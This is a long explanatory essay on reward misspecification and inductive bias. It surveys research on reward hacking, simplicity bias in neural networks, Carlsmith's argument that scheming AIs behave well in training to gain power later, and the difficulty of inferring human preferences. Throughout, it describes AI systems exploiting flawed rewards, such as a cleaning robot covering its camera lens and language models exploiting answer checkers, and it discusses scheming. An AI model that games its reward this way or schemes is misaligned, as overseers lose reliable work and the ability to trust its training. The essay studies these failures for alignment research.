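Language model training usually penalises a different quantity, the change in the probabilities of the model's actions. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but over a long task small changes add up. Suppose the factory program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hanging the cloth each second, and a new policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The action probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in any second. If the cloth stays up once hung, it covers the lens for an average of about 2% of an hour under the factory program and about 73% under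 the new policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of diabetes patients, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on true reward.

The experiments fit the theory. In the glucose simulator, the base policy earned a true reward of −72,600, and a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty earned −599,000. A penalty on action probabilities gave −73,400, no better than the base policy, whereas a penalty on occupancy gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. Both penalty results use the best penalty strength, and designers without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

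### Why the training domain does not stay fixed

Premise 1 assumes that D, the set of training situations, is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which situations come up, so D changes as the policy does. If a cloth is within reach during training and the robot happens to hang it over the lens once, D then includes a situation where the lens is covered. The proxy wrongly rewards this, so it no longer matches the intended reward within D, and the training algorithm makes the robot more likely to cover the lens again.

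A reward model is trained on human judgements of only a sample of behaviour. The policy trained against it soon reaches situations outside that sample, where the model still assigns rewards. The model can therefore be accurate on the behaviour people judged and wrong in much of the later training.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out how accurate a reward model must be to guarantee a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. If the judged sample includes every action in every situation, however rarely, then a small enough average error does guarantee a regret below any chosen limit L. It is enough for the error, as a fraction of the reward's range, to be less than

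(1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · p_min · L

where p_min is the share of the sample taken up by the rarest combination of situation and action. They show that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. For the four behaviours in the table, if later rewards do not count and L is one half, it comes to about 0.035%. The camera proxy's average error is 0.12% of the range, and its best policy has a regret of 1. In realistic tasks with enormous numbers of situations, p_min is tiny and the required accuracy is out of reach.

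Fluri and colleagues' negative result concerns a fixed error tolerance, ε. If a bad policy relies on behaviour that makes up less than ε of the sample, a reward model can match the true reward everywhere else, assign the maximum reward to that behaviour, and stay within the tolerance, yet make the bad policy optimal. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no behaviour in common, no sample is safe. For example, with a tolerance of 1% and 100 styles of harmful answer, at least one style must make up 1% of the sample or less. They give the example of harmful chatbot answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. They also prove a similar result for training with a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

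These results concern the worst reward model that fits the sample. Fluri and colleagues don't address how likely a learner is to find that model, which depends on the learner's inductive bias, but they expect deep learning to do better than the worst case.

Earlier experiments had shown that ordinary networks learn reward models of this kind. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated tasks for a robot arm. They wrote a true reward for each task, trained an expert on it, and added varying amounts of noise to the expert's actions to produce attempts of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. A network learnt a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. Finally, they trained one policy on the learnt reward and another on the true reward.

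| Task | Learnt reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learnt reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learnt reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the policies does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, an arm that folded up and spun scored 45.0, while one that behaved as intended scored 3.4.

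The feeding task shows how such an error arises. Most of the sample attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front. The network learnt to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, whereas the true reward depended on the distance between them. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from in front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head, so the learnt reward kept rising. The signed difference is also the shorter formula, since it leaves out the absolute value, but Tien and colleagues attribute the mistake to the lopsided sample and did not test for a simplicity bias. They also found that accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicted how well the resulting policy would do. They recommend collecting broader data and asking people for more judgements as training proceeds.

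How far a policy moves depends on how hard and how well it optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which, as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, the true reward either only rises, only falls, or rises to a single peak and then falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and only a very capable agent brings about a catastrophe. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and an incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted, let alone do serious harm.

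Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that reward errors have little effect if they concern only outputs that the policy was very unlikely to produce at the start. The policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced, because a policy-gradient update weights each output in proportion to its probability. The guarantee weakens quickly with training, because the initial probability of these outputs must be below a limit that shrinks as exp(−10B²T), where T is the training time and B is the length of the longest feature vector that describes an output. For B = 1, doubling T from 1 to 2 makes the limit about 22,000 times smaller. The proof also assumes a much simplified model with a single prompt. The result is a reason to expect that brief training will not be affected by many of a proxy's flaws, but a weak reason to expect the same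 of long training.

### Repairing a proxy one flaw at a time

Designers who notice a flaw in the reward can correct it and train again, but the learner may then exploit a different flaw, as when the patched proxy rules out the cloth but not dust under the rug. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language models, whose reward models are known to favour long answers whether or not they are better.

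Researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model minus a penalty for length, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. At the highest strength, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. Cautious phrases add length and reward models tend to favour a confident tone, which would explain why shorter answers became more confident.

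People usually check such a repair on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a distribution can determine whether the repair worked. They hold the reward, the repair, the true reward and the audit distribution fixed and vary only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the repair may succeed, succeed while promoting a new bias, replace one bias with another, or remove something useful and make matters worse. Every audit score is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true reward of each audited answer.

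The reason can be seen with two robots, one that never lifts rugs and one that often does. Once the owner penalises a covered lens, the first robot starts sweeping and the second hides the dust. The owner's recordings from the bare rooms are identical for both robots, and so are the scores those recordings receive.

A sufficient test of a repair is to train policies on the reward before and after it, and to compare both the true reward they earn and how far every other suspect feature has shifted. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods. None came with all of this evidence, and in five of them the true reward fell in at least one setting. The test also needs a list of suspect features, so it could still miss a substitute that nobody thought to list.

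### Errors inside and outside the training domain

Designers can make the proxy equal the intended reward on D when they can list every situation, as in a bare room or a small simulated grid. Elsewhere, the proxy is usually wrong in some situations that arise in training. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on tens of thousands of labels derived from the true reward, and the models still misjudged 2% to 7% of new pairs from the same source. Labels from human judges are less consistent than those derived from the true reward. Shang and colleagues point out that even the "verifiable" rewards used for mathematics and programming are imperfect, since answer checkers usually don't check the intermediate steps and can misread the result, and unit tests cover only part of what a program should do. Language models have learnt to exploit these flaws.

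Some errors inside D are harmless. Shang and colleagues show that giving a mediocre answer too little reward can even speed up learning, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer. Errors that give bad behaviour too much reward are harmful once the policy has found them. Each time the robot parks on a crumb and receives a 1, that is evidence for r_p over r_t. At the same 5% error rate, 43 crumbs could overturn a 180-bit bias towards the intended reward, just as 43 labels could overturn an equally strong bias towards the proxy. If training keeps rewarding the wrong behaviour, it will eventually overturn any inductive bias of fixed strength.

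A realistic proxy therefore has small errors inside D, which training reinforces, and larger ones outside it, where the learner's inductive bias determines how it generalizes. Kosoy's premise ignores the errors inside D, but it describes one important class of situations fairly well. Designers cannot let a system cause a real catastrophe just to give it a low reward, so the situations where a wrong choice would do the most damage are among the least likely to appear in D.

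## What a simplicity bias is and how far neural networks have one

Kosoy's third premise is that the learner has something like a simplicity bias. The earlier cleaning robot calculation assumed this and used invented description lengths, but there is more than one way to measure description length.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

Computer scientists define the description length of a string x as its Kolmogorov complexity, K_U(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print x. A universal machine can carry out any computation given a suitable program. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. The complexity of a reward function is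 the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate K_U, so researchers estimate it, often by compressing the string.

The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, turns these lengths into probabilities. Imagine feeding U a program made of random coin tosses. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that U prints x is

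P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that make U print x

The shortest program contributes the largest term, and P_U(x) is roughly 2^(−K_U(x)), the same form as in the robot calculation. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes such a prior as keeping every hypothesis that fits the data but favoring the simpler ones.

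All of this depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

This is because a program for V also runs on U if we put an interpreter in front of it, a program that makes U imitate V. The interpreter's length does not depend on x. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that many people ignore the choice of machine because it only adds a constant, but he is unsure when that is safe in arguments about an AI's goals.

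For two particular rewards, the constant can be large enough to reverse which one is simpler. Let U be the language of the robot calculation, in which the proxy takes 20 bits and the intended reward takes 200. Let V be a language in which the one-bit program 0 means the intended reward, and any program that begins with 1 means "run the rest on U". V can compute everything that U can, so it is also universal. In V, the intended reward takes 1 bit and the proxy takes 21, so the odds change from 2^180 to 1 for the proxy to about a million to 1 for the intended reward. This is consistent with the theorem, because an interpreter for V written in U must contain a description of the intended reward. The constant c is therefore at least 199 bits, which is more than the 180-bit gap.

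V is contrived, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer U to V. In most uses of the Solomonoff prior this hardly matters, because learners with different languages eventually agree as observations accumulate. In Kosoy's argument, no observations distinguish the hypotheses, so the evidence never outweighs the constant. Some people think simplicity is objective and that every sensible language approximates it, a view Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism" and declines to assume. Without that assumption, premise 3 is incomplete until someone specifies the learner's language, which for neural networks has to be determined by experiment.

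### What randomly chosen networks compute

In a neural network, the parameters correspond to the program. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from parameter settings to the functions the network computes. Many settings give the same function. If some functions have far more settings than others, a random setting will probably give one of the functions with more settings.

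Their main test used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate a function's complexity, they used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of outputs. All the functions that appeared often had low complexity, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

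P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Under the bound, complex functions must be rare. Simple functions can be rare too, although a function drawn at random will usually lie close to the bound.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, asked whether the simplicity bias that networks have before training also explains how they generalise after training. They used networks with S-shaped "tanh" units, whose bias is weaker when their initial weights are more spread out. They trained networks with the strong bias and networks with the weaker one on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the remaining inputs. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks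 with the strong bias generalised well if the target function was simple, and networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the same targets. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so a bias has to halve each function's probability per bit to keep complex functions from being more likely as a group. The strong bias did almost exactly that, which left every level of complexity about equally likely overall. Under the weaker bias, complex functions were more likely overall because there are so many more of them.

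So a prior close to 2^(−K) describes these networks well for individual functions, which is good evidence for premise 3. When Mingard and colleagues trained the strongly biased network 1,000 times on the same examples, the function it found most often was typically simpler than the target. That function fitted all the training data but differed from the target on other inputs, which resembles Kosoy's worry on a small scale.

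It is less clear how far this carries over to large AI systems. Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns with pictures of handwritten digits and small photographs, where spreading out the initial weights again led to more errors. But these networks were too large for the full calculation, and all the tasks were classification, with no agent or reward. They also think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces, beyond the simplicity bias networks start with.

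Simplicity in this sense also does not mean having few parameters. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

### Networks with a different bias

Part of the bias comes from the choice of activation function, the simple formula each unit in a network applies to the sum of its inputs. The usual choice, ReLU, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a second training process to design new activation functions for particular tasks. The process kept changes that helped freshly initialised networks generalise. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples.

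The new functions brought almost no improvement in image classification, and one of them came out nearly identical to a smooth variant of ReLU already in wide use. They did clearly better when the network had to output a digit's value as a number, and the more accurate networks on that task computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition with remainders, one new function designed for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU.

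Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias works well on average but is wrong for some tasks, and that designers can change it. They study small networks and only briefly discuss language models, which also have a simplicity bias.

Their experiment on shortcut learning comes closest to the cleaning robot's situation. Earlier work had found that when several features predict the label in the training data, networks tend to rely on the simplest. Teney and colleagues repeated a standard test of this with collages, each made of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Both halves predicted the correct label in training, but only one did in testing. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so when only the photograph was informative, it scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With an activation function designed to favour photographs, the network made more use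 of them, but with enough training it still ended up relying mainly on the simpler features.

So a designer can weaken a bias towards the simpler of two rules. But Teney and colleagues used distinguishing examples to find the activation function that favoured photographs. They scored the candidates on collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. To design a bias towards clean floors this way, the robot's owner would need recordings from rooms like the living room, and could also train on those recordings directly.

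### Four meanings of simplicity

Researchers use the word "simple" in at least four ways. They may call a function simple because a short program computes it, or because it is smooth, so small changes in the input seldom change the output much. They may also call a feature simple because the network learns it early in training, or a system's goal simple because it takes few words to state.

A rule can be simple in one of the first three senses but not in the other two. For example, a very short program can add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 13. But this rule is far from smooth, because raising either number by 1 always changes the answer. Ordinary networks also tend to learn such rules late. They first memorise the training examples and get new sums right only after many more training steps, a delay called grokking. In some of Teney and colleagues' runs, ReLU networks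 never generalised, while an activation function designed for addition with remainders made learning about ten times faster. A learner can therefore have a strong simplicity bias of one kind and still be slow to learn a rule that a short program can express.

In many other cases the properties are correlated. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for it and with two measures of sensitivity to the input. These measures agreed only partly, and they differed in which regularities they could detect. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists other measures researchers have used, including how close the boundary between two categories is to a straight line.

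The cleaning robot's proxy is short to state, given a program that detects dirt. But it is not a smooth function of the camera's picture, since a single crumb changes only a few pixels and turns the reward from 1 to 0. If all the dirt in training were dark, a rule based on the floor's average brightness would be smoother, and a learner biased towards smoothness might prefer it to both r_p and r_t. Kosoy's fourth premise concerns rules that are short to state, whereas most of the experiments measured how compressible or smooth a function is, so their results support the premise only as far as the two kinds of bias favour the same rules.

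### A short goal and the network that pursues it

The goal of winning at Go can be stated in a sentence, but a network that plays well enough to win needs a great many parameters. Carlsmith examined whether simpler goals imply simpler networks in a longer report on scheming, where an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. Like the counting argument, the simplicity argument starts from the many goals that would lead an AI to scheme. According to this argument, training can select the simplest of them, whereas an AI that sincerely pursues the goal its designers specified must have that particular goal, however complicated. Kosoy's argument has a similar form, with the proxy in place of the schemer's goal.

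Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of a network's simplicity. One, which he takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. He warns against a third usage, which calls a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability, since this makes it true by definition that learners favour simple hypotheses. Under that definition, premise 3 would be empty, and being able to state the proxy in a few words would be no evidence that a network favours it.

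Comparing networks by their goals alone also assumes that a network's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its world model, planning procedure and goal, and that only the goal differs. Carlsmith doubts that only the goal differs for schemers, because they also have to work out when to behave well and when to stop doing so, which may take additional parameters.

The same doubt applies to the robot. To hang the cloth, it has to recognise cloth, locate the lens and climb the sofa. If training in the bare rooms gave it only a habit of sweeping, sweeping everywhere may well be the simplest way to continue, even though "keep the picture free of dirt" is a shorter goal than the owner's. But if the robot plans its actions with a good model of the world, the same planning process can lead it to sweep or to hang the cloth, and the main difference is the goal. Kosoy has the planning robot in mind,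 since her argument is about systems that learn while in use and maximise long-term consequences. Most of the experiments on simplicity bias used networks more like the robot with only a habit.

Carlsmith then estimates how much simplicity a shorter goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty if its trainers reward it. The saving can come only from the parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the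 real differences are also very small, though he considers the estimate highly uncertain.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how the bias works. If simplicity helps only because a shorter goal frees parameters for other uses, 50 out of a trillion will make no noticeable difference. But if the prior 2^(−L) applies to goals, a gap of 50 bits means odds of about 10^15 to 1, and a network trained on labels that don't distinguish the two goals would almost certainly learn the shorter one. The experiments on small networks found this kind of exponential penalty on whole functions, but did not test whether it also applies to the part of a network that represents a goal.

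Carlsmith is sceptical of a strong bias towards simple goals because of cases like the following. If training picked the simplest long-term goal regardless of what happened in training, a system rewarded for collecting gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal. He thinks a goal related to gold coins is more likely. One could reply that concepts which matter in training become easier to use as goals, but that would favour both the proxy and the goal the designers specified.

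### How pretraining changes the bias

Large language models are pretrained to predict words in a huge body of text before they train on particular tasks. Pretraining gives a model concepts and habits that affect how it generalises later. In the terms of the invariance theorem, it can change the model's description language, and so which rules have short descriptions.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured this with RoBERTa, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing"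 and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second group had neither. They tested the models on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. They used 20 such tasks, and repeated them with a few examples in the training data that distinguished the two rules.

| Words in pretraining | Rule the models mostly followed without distinguishing examples | Share of distinguishing examples at which the grammatical rule began to prevail |
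|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Superficial | Shift incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Superficial | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Superficial | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Superficial | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, with some preference for the grammatical rule | Shift already under way at 0% |

Most of the models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules well from unambiguous examples. They had the concepts but did not use them when a more superficial rule also worked. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that learning which features matter takes far more text than learning the features themselves. This complicates Carlsmith's estimate, because even when a model already has a concept, it may be hard to get the model to follow a rule based on it.

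The largest model is a counterexample to a crude version of premise 3. Checking for the word "the" takes a much shorter program than finding the main verb and identifying its form, but this model usually followed the grammatical rule even when every training example also fitted the rule about "the". It followed grammatical rules less reliably when the alternative was a different superficial feature. The models strongly favoured rules about capital letters, for instance, and had little preference for rules about sentence length. Warstadt and colleagues suggested that more pretraining might make the preference for grammar more consistent, and language models are now pretrained on far more than 30 billion words.

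A supporter of Kosoy's argument could answer that grammar had become simple for the model because predicting words gives it constant practice with grammar. Premise 3 would then hold if description length is measured relative to what the model already knows, but premise 4 could no longer rest on how long a rule looks to a programmer. Pretraining on human text also gives a model plenty of practice at predicting what people want, but an experiment on verb endings cannot show whether the model favours the owner's wishes over a clean picture.

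### Whether a bias can outweigh reward

Alignment researchers also disagree about how a bias combines with reward. Some describe training as selecting the policies with the highest reward, with the bias breaking ties among them. Others think the two trade off, so training can produce a policy that earns less reward if the bias favours it strongly enough.

Carlsmith leans towards putting reward first. He compares training to a house buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has some other, poorly understood preferences. To predict which house the buyer chose, he would look at the prices. Yet he accepts that an inductive bias can sometimes lead to a model that does worse on the training data, just as scientists sometimes prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits better. Hubinger told him that asking which model gets the most reward for a given bias, and asking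 which model the bias favours most for a given reward, are two ways of looking at the same question. On that view both amount to maximising something like

reward − λ × complexity

and the disagreement is about λ, the weight of the bias. Tie-breaking is the limiting case in which λ is positive but vanishingly small.

A learner that follows Bayes' rule weighs a rule's simplicity against the reward it earns. It can favor a simple rule that fails in a rare kind of training room over a longer one that works everywhere, until the robot has seen enough rare rooms to outweigh the difference in length. In a long training run, this happens early unless the rare rooms are very rare.

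Valle Pérez and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues trained their networks until no errors remained, so they compared only functions that fit the training data equally well. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a simplicity bias does more than break ties. Warstadt and colleagues' results are more informative. When the superficial rule gave the wrong answer for 0.1% of the training sentences, or ten out of 10,000, the model pretrained on 1 billion words still mostly followed that rule on new sentences. It had either accepted a slightly worse training score or memorised the ten exceptions. Critics of the tie-breaking view also point to a maze experiment in which an agent trained to find cheese learnt a mixture of aims, some of which would not have earned full reward in training.

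Under Kosoy's first premise, the proxy and the intended reward are tied throughout training, so the dispute makes no difference, but it does matter for realistic proxies, which have some errors inside D. If the bias trades off against reward, a system biased towards the intended goal could keep that goal despite being rewarded for a few mistakes, such as parking on crumbs. Likewise, a system biased towards the proxy could keep the proxy even after its designers added a few corrective examples.

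Sustained training can still overcome either bias. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and supposes that each training step can at least halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may include more than a million. But the steps narrow the candidates only if the rewards favour one goal over another.

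## How complex human preferences are beside their rivals

Kosoy's fourth premise, that human preferences are complex and a rule about bits in the input is simple, is clearly right for a programmer starting from scratch. It is less clear for a learner that already has a detailed model of people, which might be able to refer to what someone wants without spelling it out. But a model of people also makes some rival rules easier to describe, and a few of those are harder to rule out than the robot's clean picture.

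### Why human values have no short description

Much of the argument that human preferences are complex goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment. His 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a machine that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its center. The building explodes and throws her body clear. He can add that she must be alive, and then unhurt, but each addition leaves other bad outcomes he has not thought to exclude. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it covers everything the person cares about.

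The claim that human preferences are complex is about description length. Yudkowsky thinks evolution left people with many separate concerns, such as friendship, novelty and freedom, and that no short formula sums them up. Kosoy's premise is about what people want. For example, an owner who wants a clean floor also wants the vase to stay intact. It therefore makes little difference to the premise that a philosopher who believes only pleasure has value would disagree with Yudkowsky.

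In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky added that a description of human values with one part missing may be nearly worthless. For example, a future shaped by every human value except the dislike of repetition might consist of one excellent experience, repeated forever. A simplicity bias makes such omissions likely. Suppose that 12 of the 200 bits in the cleaning robot's intended reward encode the rule that earrings go back on the table. Without that rule the reward takes 188 bits, so the learner favours the shorter version by 2^12 to 1, or 4,096 to 1. Three labels about earrings, at 4.25 bits each, would provide 12.75 bits, just enough to reverse this. But the owner would also have to provide labels for every other rule, including those nobody has put into words.

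### Length relative to a model of people

Describing the owner's wishes takes 200 bits if the machine has no prior information. Computer scientists also define a conditional complexity, K_U(x | M), which is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine U print x when M is available as input. If M is a detailed model of people, the program only has to pick out the part of M that represents what the owner wants, instead of listing the rules about earrings and jigsaws.

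Suppose M contains about 33,000 concepts, each as easy to pick out as any other. Specifying one then takes about 15 bits, because 2^15 = 32,768. M shortens the proxy's description much less, say from 20 bits to 18, because knowledge of people is little help in describing a picture with no dirt in it. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how far the odds can move.

| | Intended reward | Proxy | Odds when the training data fit both |
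|---|---|---|---|
| Described from nothing | 200 bits | 20 bits | 2^180 to 1 for the proxy |
| Described given M | 15 bits | 18 bits | 8 to 1 for the intended reward |

The invariance theorem allows a reversal like this, and here the change of language comes from ordinary knowledge.

The learner does need to have M, the model of people, already. M might take a million bits, and a robot that learns from nothing in bare rooms would have no use for it because there are no people there to predict. The robot would strongly favor the 20-bit proxy. But if the learner also has data that only a model of people can explain, such as a large body of text, every hypothesis that fits all the data includes M. The million bits then count equally against both rewards, leaving only the difference between 15 and 18 bits. Pretrained language models are roughly in this position, though even they may have a concept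 without readily using it in a new rule, as Warstadt and colleagues found with grammar.

When the lengths differ by only three bits, a few labels matter more than the bias. The three bits give odds of 8 to 1 for the intended reward. If the robot parks on a single crumb and receives a 1, that label favours the proxy by 19 to 1 at the earlier error rate, and the odds become about 2.4 to 1 against the intended reward. One correct label from the living room would instead raise the odds for the intended reward to 152 to 1.

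### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the strongest version of this reply in *Alignment by Default*, a 2020 LessWrong post. It relies on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but its temperature, its pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict its effect on anything some distance away. According to the hypothesis, much of the world can be summarised in this way, and most learners that have to predict it will arrive at the same summaries. That would explain why a child can learn the word "tree" from a few examples and mean by it what everyone else means. It would also mean that many of the concepts inside a neural network match human ones, even if nobody designed the network to make them match.

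Wentworth thought human values might be one of these natural concepts, since knowing what people want is a compact way to predict much of what they do. A network trained only to predict would then represent human values before it received any reward. Later training would only have to indicate which existing concept the network should pursue. A flawed reward could do that, because a few wrong labels would do no harm if no other concept in the network fitted the labels better.

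This version of the cancellation hope includes a mechanism. The designers train on a flawed proxy, and the learner's bias towards concepts it already has would lead it to the intended goal. Wentworth put the chance of alignment happening this way at only about 10%, though he thought many plans that were more elaborate were no more likely to succeed.

The plan fails if the network has no compact concept of what people want, or if some other concept fits the labels better. Yudkowsky has mostly worried about something like the second possibility. He expects very capable systems to understand what people value but doubts that training will make them pursue it. The first is also serious, because a system can predict people without determining what they want.

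### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Consider a program that watches a person in order to infer the person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the person by a pair. One member is the reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. The pair fits the person's behaviour, π, if

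p(R) = π

To separate this problem from the difficulty of learning, they assume the program already knows π, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation and gains nothing from further observation. Without any assumption about the planner p, every reward function R is possible, because some planner turns it into π. They then ask whether a simplicity bias would choose the right pair of planner and reward function.

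Suppose the robot's owner drops crumbs at breakfast every day and sweeps the floor on Sundays. Most people would conclude that the owner wants a clean floor but puts off sweeping. The behaviour also fits much odder descriptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every outcome has a reward of 0 | Acts this way whatever the reward |
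| To do exactly what the owner does: 1 for each actual action and 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what the owner does: −1 for each actual action and 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

These descriptions are about as short as any that fit. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so a program that prints any fitting pair needs only a few more bits to print π. It follows that no fitting pair can be much shorter than π itself. Each degenerate pair, for its part, takes only a few instructions to build from π. If c is the length of those few instructions, then

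K(π) − c ≤ K(any fitting pair), and K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

A second result is that a simplicity bias cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and it takes only a few more bits to write. If (p, R) is the sensible description, in which the owner wants a clean floor and is fairly good at getting one, then (−p, −R) is the description in which the owner wants a dirty floor and is systematically bad at getting one.

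Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, but only as a conjecture. Their evidence is that even when people know exactly what someone does, they have to make many further choices to decide which actions count as mistakes. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Answers about a person's own values can depend on the order of the questions, so asking the person does not settle the matter. Nobody has found a short rule for the task, despite a long search. It would be hard to turn any of this into a number of bits, but it suggests that a description of what a person wants is long even given π.

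Armstrong and Mindermann exclude contrived languages by considering only those in which the operations above are short. They also show that the problem remains even if one counts running time as well as length. Requiring a simple reward or a simple planner does not help either, because each degenerate pair already has one or the other.

The way out is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The usual choice is noisy rationality, on which a person takes an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

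P(action) ∝ exp(value of action)

This assumption fixes the planner, so it excludes both the degenerate pairs and the reversed one. It is also too strong, because it treats every systematic error as a preference. It implies, for example, that an owner who always puts off sweeping until Sunday likes having crumbs on the floor until then. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions will be enough. One approach starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to a person's systematic errors.

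Another possible way to tell rewards apart is to look at how a person decides. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She might want his money and have worked out from her cards that she is probably ahead. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here but lead to the same action. Her decision procedure would distinguish them, because it would rely on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behavior in the second. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is difficult to determine in both brains and neural networks.

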